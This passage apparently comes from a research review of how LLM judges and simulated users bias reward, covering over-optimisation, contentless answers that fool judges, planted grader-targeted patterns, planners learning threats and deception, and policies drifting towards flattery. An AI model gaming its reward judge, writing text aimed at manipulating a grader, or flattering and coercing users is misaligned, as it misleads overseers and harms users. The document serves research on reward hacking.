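A longer reply gives a judge more text in which to find something that meets a criterion. Training may also lead judges to favor length, because developers tune chat models on human ratings of answers, and longer answers are often more complete. In the earlier example, length as well as flattery could have helped the chair buyer's offer with three added sentences of praise outscore the plain offer.

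Samanta and colleagues also attribute their judges' disagreement with people to sensitivity to assistant-style wordiness. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tested for this directly by lengthening one answer and checking whether the verdict changed. It used systems in which a judge and a critic debate before the final score. In the example it prints, neither model preferred the padded answer, so the bias does not appear every time.

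SOTOPIA is a counterexample for goal completion. In conversations with each other and with GPT-4, people averaged 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 averaged 45.5, but the GPT-4 judge gave people about 6 for goal completion and the GPT-4 agent 4.85. People's better bargaining outweighed any advantage GPT-4 gained from length. Believability scores were surprisingly close, at 9.25 for GPT-4 and 9.10 to 9.15 for people, given that GPT-4 wrote nearly three times as much per turn.

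### The order of the candidates

When a judge compares several replies in one prompt, it may favour one because of its place in the list. An early reply can become the standard for the rest, and a late one can benefit from being the most recent. Given an offer of $80 with a reason and an offer of $85 in cash, such a judge might choose whichever comes first. In an example from *Judging with Many Minds*, swapping the order of two answers changed the debating models' final verdict.

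Yang and colleagues used a judge to choose among candidate replies for their debt collector. They tried to cancel the judge's position bias by scoring each list in its original and reversed order, then adding each reply's two scores. This cancels a bias that changes by the same amount from each place to the next, but not one that favours the ends of the list. For example, if the judge gives an extra point to whichever reply comes first, two equally good replies each get the point once and their totals match. With four equally good replies, the first and last each get the point once, but the middle two never do.

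*MA2P* randomised the order in which the judge saw the two dialogues. Over many comparisons, this keeps the order from favouring either system, though individual verdicts may still be wrong. A judge that scores one transcript at a time, as in SOTOPIA, avoids order effects because it has no second dialogue to compare.

### Preference for the judge's own style

A language model assigns high probability to text that resembles its own, and it may treat familiar wording as a sign of quality. In the peace-making scenario, a hurt friend might say, "I looked for you all night." A judge model that writes in a counselling style might prefer "I appreciate you sharing this, and I want to honour how we both feel", although few friends talk that way.

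A judge's preference for its own style is hard to separate from a preference for the style that most chat models share. The transplant test supports a preference for the shared style, since the favoured agent sounded like an assistant. The evidence that judges favour their own style in particular is mixed. SOTOPIA's judge scored human players higher on goals than its own model, and in *DiPS*, GPT-4o-mini judged more strictly than people did, even though it wrote the lines for both the operator and the resident.

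*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark of 17 models in multi-turn dialogue, requires the simulated user, the judge and the model under test to come from different families. It also replaces the main judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to see how far the results depend on the judge. The new judge could favour the two DeepSeek models among the 17, but a rise in their scores relative to the others would also be a direct sign of family preference. Separating families does not remove preferences that all the families share because of similar training.

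### Polish and warmth over substance

A judge can see courtesy and fluent grammar in every sentence, but to notice an empty promise or a wrong fact, it has to compare parts of the conversation with each other or with the world. A seller who says, "I hear you, and I truly want this to work for both of us", but stays at $95 has conceded nothing, while one who says "85, fine" has closed the deal. A judge asked about the relationship may reasonably prefer the warmer seller, but if that warmth also raises the buyer's goal score, the judge has credited a concession the seller didn't make.

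*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' preferences among models did not correlate with the models' performance on more concrete measures of alignment.

In an earlier paper also called *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created deliberately flawed answers and compared how crowd workers, experts and language models rated them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This evidence comes from general-purpose answers, not long social conversations. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) criticises the widely used MT-Bench for a similar limitation, because its two-turn conversations don't show how models deteriorate in longer ones.

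Wu and Aji proposed rating each quality separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. This improved the language models' ratings, especially for factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings. People may therefore share some of the preference for polish, and a judge could agree closely with crowd workers by making the same mistake.

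## Which judge errors does training exploit?

A policy trained on a judge's scores may exploit only one of the judge's many biases. Which one depends on the policy as well as the judge, because training can reward only the replies that the policy writes. This section starts with purely random errors, because selecting replies for high scores makes those scores overstate quality even when the judge is unbiased.

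### The best of 16 replies

Suppose the chair buyer's policy writes 16 replies to the seller, and a developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. Assume the replies' true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's error also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to quality. The judge's scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply's score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

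Its true quality will average only about 1.25. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for this case. When quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the share of the score gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

which here is 1/(1 + 1), or half. The developer has still gained something, since a reply picked at random would average 0 and a perfect judge would have found one averaging 1.77. The judge's score just makes the gain look twice as large as it is.

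By the same rule, true quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The best of 1,000 replies would score about 4.6 and have a true quality of about 2.3. This kind of random error can inflate a score, but it can't explain why some policies get worse while their scores rise.

### Errors that recur

If the judge scores the chosen reply again with a fresh random error, the second score will average 1.25, because the luck that got the reply chosen doesn't repeat. A bias would affect both scores. The table splits the judge's error in three ways, each with a total standard deviation of 1.

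| Judge's error | First score | Second score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely random | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half the variance random, half repeatable | 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| Entirely repeatable | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

If a reply scores lower when the judge scores it again, luck raised the first score, but a stable score doesn't prove that the reply is good. A judge that always gives the same text the same score will also repeat errors caused only by one reply's exact wording. A policy can learn from an error only if the error recurs across many replies that share some feature.

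If the judge gives two undeserved points to one reply in ten at random, the resulting updates push the policy in different directions and mostly cancel, because those replies have nothing in common. If the undeserved points always go to replies that praise the seller, the updates all push the policy toward praising the seller.

For judges that only pass or fail a reply, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe how random errors weaken the reward. If the judge wrongly passes a share ρ⁺ of bad replies and wrongly fails a share ρ⁻ of good ones, the average difference in reward between good and bad replies is

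J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If both shares are 20 per cent, good replies earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2, so J is 0.6 and the policy still learns to give good replies, but from a weaker signal. When J is zero, it learns nothing, and when J is negative, it learns to give bad replies.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, reversing the rewards on 40 per cent of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final mathematics score only from 75.85 to 72.02 per cent, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed. Random errors can also lower the final result when training has a fixed budget or penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point.

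*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding known faults to a correct checker of arithmetic answers. Random errors delayed learning. So did a fault that rejected right answers in a common format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Faults that let wrong answers pass did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 85.6 per cent with a correct checker, 64.3 per cent with one that passed any reply containing a certain polite opening word, and 0.6 per cent with one that passed any reply containing the name of a programming language.

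The outcome depended on the behaviour that accompanied each trigger word. The first fault rewarded polite openings. A model can open politely and still do the sum correctly, so training stopped making progress once almost every reply earned full reward. The second fault led models to write code that nobody ran and then fill in an arbitrary result. Egashira and colleagues measure the effect of the accompanying behaviour with conditional advantage, the average advantage that replies containing the trigger would get from a correct checker. Triggers that were common at the start caused collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

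The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the right one, training levelled off. Accepting only those on one side halved the range of accepted errors but gave worse results, apparently because the models learned to err consistently in one direction.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect reward. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised the policy against a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

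The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score R:

- choosing the best of n replies: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. When a developer chooses the best of n replies, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

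With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, choosing the best of 16 replies gains 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

Random error of the kind in the first example cannot make the gold score fall, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the small model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the small model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The gold score fell more slowly with larger reward models. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

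*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length cannot have been the only feature the policies exploited.

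Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, letting the policy move further brings no more gain. More data helps very slowly. If the data is the limit, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among random draws on noisy feedback, which is essentially the best-of-16 problem.

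All three studies used a language model as the measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves therefore leave out any difference between the gold score and what people want. The curves show how far a developer can safely optimise a reward, but not what the policy will do once it starts to exploit that reward.

### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one exploit when a training run collapsed. The policy was answering questions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each reply matched a reference answer. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge consistently passed them. Gupta and Joshi report that a single phrase came to make up 94 per cent of the outputs.

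The researchers then tested judges on five sets of questions, using ten answers with no content. Some were stock openings, and others were little more than a punctuation mark. The table also shows how well four of the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers.

| Judge | Contentless answers accepted | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 0.88 |
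| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 0.80 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people better than a smaller model from the same family did, but it accepted more than five times as many contentless answers. An agreement test on ordinary answers cannot reveal this weakness because almost none of those answers are contentless. The results also show that a larger judge isn't reliably safer.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned new judges on data that included 20,000 opening sentences labelled as failures. These judges accepted almost none of the ten contentless answers and still agreed well with people. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested the new judges in reinforcement learning, where a policy might find something else that they accept.

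### Predicting the first exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict an exploit before training starts. Their measure, exposure, is the share of the starting policy's replies that contain a flawed pattern (propensity) multiplied by the share of cases in which the judge wrongly accepts that pattern (the false-positive rate). The policy wrote 256 replies per training step in their experiments, so they report exposure times 256, which is the expected number of replies per step that earn a reward through the pattern.

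The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the task was to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The researchers assembled 14 kinds of flawed answer, including single symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness and text written to look like an instruction to the grader. To measure each judge's false-positive rates, they gave it an example of each kind on 471 problems. They measured propensity from 4,000 replies.

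Without intervention, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 replies. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with flawed ones. They created three starting policies and rotated the amounts, so that each pattern made up 0.3 per cent of the examples for one policy, 1.2 per cent for another and 4.0 per cent for the third. Because the propensity for each pattern changed while a judge's false-positive rates stayed the same, the experiment could test whether propensity itself matters.

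The main experiment used seven judges and 36 training runs. Four judges scored answers to both hard and easy problems from all three starting policies, in 24 runs. Three other judges scored only hard problems, in nine runs, and the last three runs used a policy without any flawed examples. Every run used GRPO for 300 steps, and the judge supplied the only reward. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

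The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. In five of the 12, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The policy did not exploit the judge in any of the three runs without flawed examples.

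In the main runs, flawed answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and a developer would probably notice that many. So Lyu and colleagues trained six more policies with only two patterns each, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure and one of its factors would predict opposite results. The table shows two of these runs.

| Run and pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewarded replies expected per step | Exploited first? |
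|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Run 1: unsupported claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Run 2: unsupported claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Run 2: text posing as a system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure identified the right pattern in all six runs. Auditing only the judge would have identified the wrong one in the first run, as would counting only the policy's habits in the second.

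It also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. In the main runs, a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before the researchers counted it as exploited, so patterns with twice the exposure were exploited in about half the time. Blocking the exploited pattern helped little. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected it, the policy exploited a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the first. Gandhi and colleagues had the same experience when they patched their dialogue reward one exploit at a time.

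Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later switched to a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group of replies, the group's average reward is high, and an update can reinforce only a pattern that scores even higher.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The policy exploited a pattern on hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and never on easy ones. The original policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times.

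The way GRPO calculates advantages helps to explain this. When two of eight replies succeed, as in the chair example, each success gets an advantage of +1.73, but when five succeed, each gets only +0.77. An accepted exploit is therefore worth more when honest attempts usually fail. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of replies to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of replies to easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems.

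Training reinforces a trick only if the judge also accepts it more often than the average reply. If a pattern has a false-positive rate of 61 per cent and the judge accepts 21 per cent of all replies, the average advantage of writing the pattern is about +1.0. If the judge accepts 64 per cent of all replies, the advantage is about −0.06, so training does not reinforce the pattern. Adding this comparison to the exposure measure improved its predictions a little, mostly by ruling out common patterns on easy problems. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

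### Why the more accurate judge was exploited more

One judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and another was the same model fine-tuned to check answers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3 to 97.9 per cent. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers but accepted strange ones more often. It accepted a lone symbol on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original, and a contentless opening on 61 per cent, compared with 37 per cent. The accuracy test used 1,000 of the policy's own answers, half right and half wrong, and the flawed patterns were too rare among them to affect the result. Both runs in each matched pair started from the same policy, so the difference came from the judges.

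The most accurate of the four main judges, at 98.5 per cent, accepted almost none of the patterns, and no policy exploited it, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make a judge easier to exploit.

### What this could mean for dialogue

Lyu and colleagues studied a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, using short mathematical answers and patterns they had planted. They could also check every answer against a known solution. Nobody appears to have tested exposure as a predictor in negotiation, persuasion or emotional support, so what follows is an inference.

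Dialogue policies may already have exploitable habits without researchers planting them. Chat models often validate feelings, agree with the other person and write at length. In SOTOPIA, for example, GPT-4 wrote far longer turns than people did. If a judge gives even slightly too much credit for such habits, they could have high exposure because models already show them so often. Gandhi and colleagues saw exploits consistent with this, such as very long replies and repeated reaffirmation, but they did not measure exposure before training.

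Exposure needs adapting because a dialogue judge usually gives a graded score. Suppose a share p of replies has some feature that doesn't affect their true quality, and the judge gives those replies b undeserved points. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of σ, the feature's average extra advantage is b(1 − p)/σ. Multiplying by p gives a rough measure of how hard the updates push the policy towards the feature:

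p(1 − p)b / σ

With a standard deviation of 2, as in the chair example, a half-point bonus for validation that appears in half of all replies gives a pressure of 0.0625. A five-point bonus for a trick that appears in one reply out of fifty gives 0.049. The pressure is greater for the common habit, even though its bonus is ten times smaller and much harder to notice in a test of the judge.

The formula also shows that the analogy with mathematics fails when nearly every reply earns the same bonus. If 95 per cent of replies already validate the other person, the pressure falls to about 0.012, because the bonus mostly cancels out. Training might then favour stronger or more frequent validation. The pressure on length is less likely to fall in this way, because replies to the same prompt nearly always differ in length.

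Difficult conversations may be the riskiest, as hard problems were in mathematics. When a stubborn seller rejects every offer, all the replies fail, and the judge may rank them largely by warmth or polish. The harm would depend on whether the policy still bargains. By analogy with Egashira and colleagues' results, adding validation to good bargaining might only stop the policy from improving, while agreeing instead of bargaining could lead it to accept $95.

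An experiment with planted biases gives some indirect support. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added known biases to judges that follow a rubric and recorded when policies began to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, starting after 68 to 478 steps. Exploitation began later for biases less closely tied to the task. Validation is part of consoling someone, so a policy trained on such conversations might exploit a judge's bias towards validation early.

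A developer could test this inference by having people and the judge rate pairs of replies that differ only in validation, agreement or length. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show how much undeserved credit the judge gives each feature. The developer would also count how often each feature appears in the starting policy's replies. From these two measurements, the developer could record a prediction of which feature should increase first, then train the policy to see whether it does.

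## How much of the problem comes from the simulated partner?

A model can also gain reward without skill when its simulated partner gives in too easily, and tests of the judge will miss this. Suppose the simulated seller drops the chair's price to $80 as soon as the buyer sounds annoyed. A judge that gives the buyer 10 for goal completion is right, because the buyer got the price it wanted, but the score overstates the buyer's skill if most real sellers would have held out. A reward computed from the price would overstate it too, so removing the judge doesn't fix the problem.

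Simulated partners often seem easy to deal with. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) observes that language models playing people in distress tend to describe their troubles clearly, respond constructively and accept support within a few turns. It argues that this can make support systems look better than they are, so it tests them with simulated people who resist, say little or interpret everything negatively.

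### Planners that settle on one strategy

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, examined how simulation shapes the strategies that dialogue planners choose. A planner picks a strategy for each turn, such as making a counter-offer or citing a fact, and a language model writes the line. The study compared four planners:

- PPDPP learns by reinforcement learning from conversations between language models.
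- TRIP also learns this way, but has a language model infer the other person's state of mind and next move.
- GDP-Zero doesn't train a policy. It simulates possible continuations before each choice.
- DPDP uses a learned policy for routine turns and a search like GDP-Zero's for difficult ones.

Each planner haggled over Craigslist goods, comforted people in distress and asked for donations to Save the Children. The researchers measured preference bias by comparing the strategies a planner chose with those that suited the context, with higher scores meaning stronger bias. They measured the variety of strategies by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of turns on which the planner used strategy i. The table gives both measures with GPT-4.1 as the language model.

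| Method | Bias: negotiation | Bias: support | Bias: persuasion | Entropy: negotiation | Entropy: support | Entropy: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| PPDPP | 1.64 | 1.61 | 2.92 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| TRIP | 2.51 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 1.91 |
| DPDP | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.94 |

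PPDPP's result on persuasion is the most extreme. If the entropies are in bits, 2.08 corresponds to choosing evenly among about four strategies, and 0.26 to using one strategy about 96 per cent of the time and a second for the rest.

PPDPP and TRIP had higher bias and lower entropy than plain prompting in all three tasks, and the same was true with LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen-32B. The two planners that search were less extreme, and in emotional support both had lower bias than plain prompting with all three language models. The paper's claim that every planner is biased is therefore too broad. Bias and entropy can also give conflicting results. In emotional support with GPT-4.1, GDP-Zero's bias fell, but its entropy more than halved.

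If one appeal persuades most people to donate, a good planner should use it often, so a narrow range of strategies isn't necessarily a fault. The results are more worrying if the favoured strategy depends on which language model simulates the partner.

### Swapping the models

Huang and colleagues tested this by changing which language model filled each role. The system model spoke for the planner, the user model played the other person, and the critic decided whether the goal had been reached and assigned the reward. Any of three language models could fill each role, which gave 27 assignments per planner. With four planners and three tasks, they ran 324 experiments.

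For each pair of assignments, they calculated a convergence score, defined as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of strategy frequencies. The score ranges from 0, when the two sets have no strategies in common, to 1, when the frequencies are identical. For example, if a buyer makes counter-offers on 80 per cent of turns with one seller and 20 per cent with another, and cites facts on the other turns, the score is 0.72. If the shares are 95 and 5 per cent, it falls to about 0.29.

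Changing the simulated partner (the user model) altered the planners' strategies more than changing the judge (the critic) did. In price negotiation, convergence scores were 0.2 to 0.4 when the user model changed, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 when only the system model or the critic changed. In emotional support, scores were 0.1 to 0.3 when the user model changed.

The effect of the critic in the other tasks is less clear, because the paper's explanation contradicts its numbers. Huang and colleagues report convergence of 0.4 in persuasion and 0.8 in emotional support when the critic changed. They say critics agree more about persuasion, where a donation is easy to recognise, than about emotional support, where progress is subjective, but that would make convergence higher in persuasion. Even if the two numbers were swapped by mistake, the critic's 0.4 in emotional support would still be above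 the 0.1 to 0.3 for the user model.

Judges can still cause problems. A critic's preferences can have little effect on its scores when it mainly has to recognise a deal, but much more when it rates the warmth or quality of a conversation. Low convergence can also reflect skill, since a good negotiator treats a stubborn seller differently from an anxious one. The experiment shows that planners adapt to the language model they face, but it can't show whether the result suits any real person.

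### Why varied personas did not help

Simulating many kinds of people, an obvious remedy, raised the preference bias in experiments by Huang and colleagues. They gave the user models personas based on the Big Five personality traits and on decision-making styles. The bias rose in all 36 combinations of planner, language model and task, by an average of 0.28. The largest rise was from 1.20 to 2.17, for GDP-Zero in emotional support with GPT-4.1.

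The paper reports that the difference is not statistically significant, but also that personas often make the bias worse. A rise in all 36 comparisons would be very unlikely if personas had no effect and the comparisons were independent, but they are not fully independent because they share models and personas. The safest reading is that personas showed no sign of reducing the bias and may have increased it.

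Huang and colleagues suggest that personas make simulated people more predictable. A user model told to be logical may respond well to every appeal to credibility, and one told to be emotional to every emotional appeal. The planner can then learn which appeal works on which persona. The personas in a run also share one language model, so if that model gives in too easily, the logical and emotional personas may both do so.

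### Threats, minimising and deception

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added harmful strategies to the planners' options. In negotiation, the planner could threaten, make aggressive demands or disparage the goods. In emotional support, it could minimise the person's problem, interrupt, confront or give orders. In persuasion, it could keep asking, coerce, shame or deceive. The researchers worded the prompts to get past the language models' safety training, and the models carried out the harmful strategies in 81 to 86 per cent of checks.

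Over ten epochs of training with GPT-4.1 as the simulator, the two planners tested chose these strategies increasingly often, and their success rates often rose too. Harm itself earned no reward, but threats helped to secure deals, and orders and minimising led simulated help-seekers to say that they felt better. The experiment shows that the reward didn't discourage these strategies, but not that a planner would invent them, since the researchers supplied them.

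The paper illustrates the problem with a negotiation over a sofa and loveseat. The buyer offers $380, and the seller then asks for $550. The table shows the price from that point on.

| Buyer's next move | Paper's label | Seller's new price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the style bulky and the fabric dated | Subjective criticism | $520 | $30 |
| Says the seller may have to pay movers | Threat | $500 | $20 |
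| Cites similar sales at about $430 | Information | $480 | $20 |
| Offers $420 as a final price | Aggressive demand | $450 | $30 |
| Says $450 is over the limit | Counter without a price | $430 | $20 |
| Says $420 now or no deal | Threat | $420 | $10 |

Huang and colleagues present this as successful manipulation of a seller that training has made too compliant. But the seller lowered its price after every move, by an average of $22.50 after the four labelled inappropriate and by $20 after each of the two ordinary ones. The example is better evidence that this seller always gives way than that threats are especially effective. Many people would also regard an ultimatum over a used sofa as normal haggling.

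A critic that recorded a good deal for this buyer would be correct. Huang and colleagues did not test the planners on people, so their claim that such tactics fail in the real world is an inference. The inference is reasonable for emotional support, where a person may say they feel better just to end the conversation.

### A simulated user that supplies the reward

In the planners' training, the partner and the critic were separate roles. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) combines both roles in one simulated user, which has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the user model reasons about how the reply made the character feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and then answers. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

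Suppose a character whose flatmate has moved out without warning starts with a score of 50. Replying with a list of places to advertise the room may lower her score to 40, while recognising her hurt may raise it to 60. If her score is 85 when the conversation ends, the policy's reward is 0.85.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with PPO on 500 scenarios and wrote a plan before each reply. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. On 100 test scenarios, the policy's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Without the plan, the average score reached 61.7. GPT-4o scored 79.9 on the same test.

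The gain was smaller in casual conversation, which the training did not cover. The trained model scored 62.1 there, up from 37.8, while GPT-4o scored 80.9. So some of what the model learned carried over beyond the training scenarios, but it was still worse at casual conversation than GPT-4o, even by the simulator's scores.

### Is the emotion score verifiable?

In mathematics, a verifiable reward usually comes from comparing an answer with a known solution. Wang, Ma and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable because the simulator derives each change in score by following set reasoning steps based on the character's persona, history and goals. They describe the scores as deterministic and say that using them avoids the opacity of a learned reward model.

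A developer can read the reason for each change in the score and check whether it fits the character and their hidden intention. If a character wants someone to listen, for example, a score that rises after a lecture is probably wrong. But the only evidence of how the character felt is a language model's output, so the score is more accurately called traceable than verifiable. A score that comes out the same twice may still be wrong, and a policy can exploit a repeatable error more easily than a random one.

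Wang, Ma and colleagues also report that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in single replies. This supports using the simulator to compare existing models. But the SOTOPIA-π results showed that agreement before training doesn't guarantee agreement after a policy has been trained on the score.

The hidden intentions also determine what counts as good support. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants to hear that they were not at fault, and in another 57 they want sincere praise for what they did. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the policy is meant to earn reward by agreeing with or praising the character, whether or not the character deserves it. In 132 others, the character wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of the problem, so a policy that flattered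 everyone should lose points there if the simulator follows the hidden intentions.

The default simulator does not enforce it strictly. According to the paper's appendix, the default user is receptive and may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses the user's goal. Its emotion score rose after 52.4 per cent of the sample replies that the researchers tested. They also built a stricter user that reveals less and requires the policy to address its goal, and that user's score rose after only 33.1 per cent. The table shows the results of training and testing policies that plan before replying.

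| User in training | Score with the default user | Score with the strict user |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Strict | 66.4 | 44.7 |

The policy trained with the default user scored almost 20 points lower with the strict one. That drop may overstate how much of the policy's gain was false, because the untrained model would probably also have scored lower with the strict user. The paper doesn't report that score, so readers can't calculate the policy's gain with the strict user.

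Making the partner tougher can make training less effective. In the bottom row, the policy trained with the strict user did worse even when tested with the strict user. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a reserved, demanding user gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn from. A price script that only passes or fails also gives too little feedback. A partner may therefore have to be somewhat easy at first, and a developer could make it stricter as the policy improves, though the paper didn't test such a schedule.

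Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that the policy didn't exploit the reward through length, because its replies became longer only after its scores had risen. This timing is evidence against padding as the main cause of the higher scores, but it doesn't rule out other easy ways to please the simulator, such as praise, which became much more frequent during training.

### Users who gaslight and escalate

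*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained models on less cooperative simulated users. These users follow six adversarial patterns and may gaslight the model, escalate the conflict or press for unconditional validation. The scoring penalises formulaic replies. The researchers ran 480 dialogues across eight conditions, using two RLVER models and two untuned Qwen models, each with and without reasoning before it replied.

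The best RLVER model had a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untuned model of the same size, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. None of its dialogues collapsed, and it detected users' hidden intentions 47 per cent more often. The training therefore did more than prepare it for polite people who open up readily.

The Emotional Consistency Score assesses how well a model tracks the user's emotional state, as opposed to improving it. On this measure, the RLVER model was not significantly different from the untuned one (p = 0.650), even though it had become better at raising the user's score. This would be expected if it had learned replies that generally please this kind of user, though its better detection of hidden intentions suggests that it also learned to read users in some respects.

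The adversarial users don't seem to have been very hard to please. The untuned model scored 0.761 with them, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 13.3 out of 100 with the original users. The scoring differs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think the new test is harder. A high score is also ambiguous when the user demands unconditional validation, because the policy could earn it by giving in. Penalising formulaic replies discourages stock reassurance, but the policy could still give in with a reply tailored to the user.

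S K and colleagues limit their conclusions to this family of simulators and say the results are not evidence of internal understanding or readiness for clinical use. Their test changed how the simulated user behaved, but that user was still a language model deciding whether it felt better.

### The argument for learning from reactions

Despite these problems, a reaction can contain information that a judge would miss if it saw only the policy's reply. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Listening to the Echo* that rubrics reward replies that look supportive to an expert, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", even if they leave the person feeling unheard. A single low score also doesn't show whether the policy gave advice too early or dismissed the person's feelings. The person's next message may show both whether they felt heard and what the policy did wrong.

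In Reaction Aware Policy Optimization, the policy writes several replies to the same message, and a user model reacts to each one. A judge then compares all the replies and reactions, ranks and scores them, and writes a critique of each. GRPO uses the scores as usual.

The method also uses the critique to correct individual words in the lowest-scoring reply. It calculates how likely the policy was to write each token, then how likely it would have been after reading the reaction and the critique. In simplified form, the combined advantage for a token is

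A = A_reply + η log(q / p)

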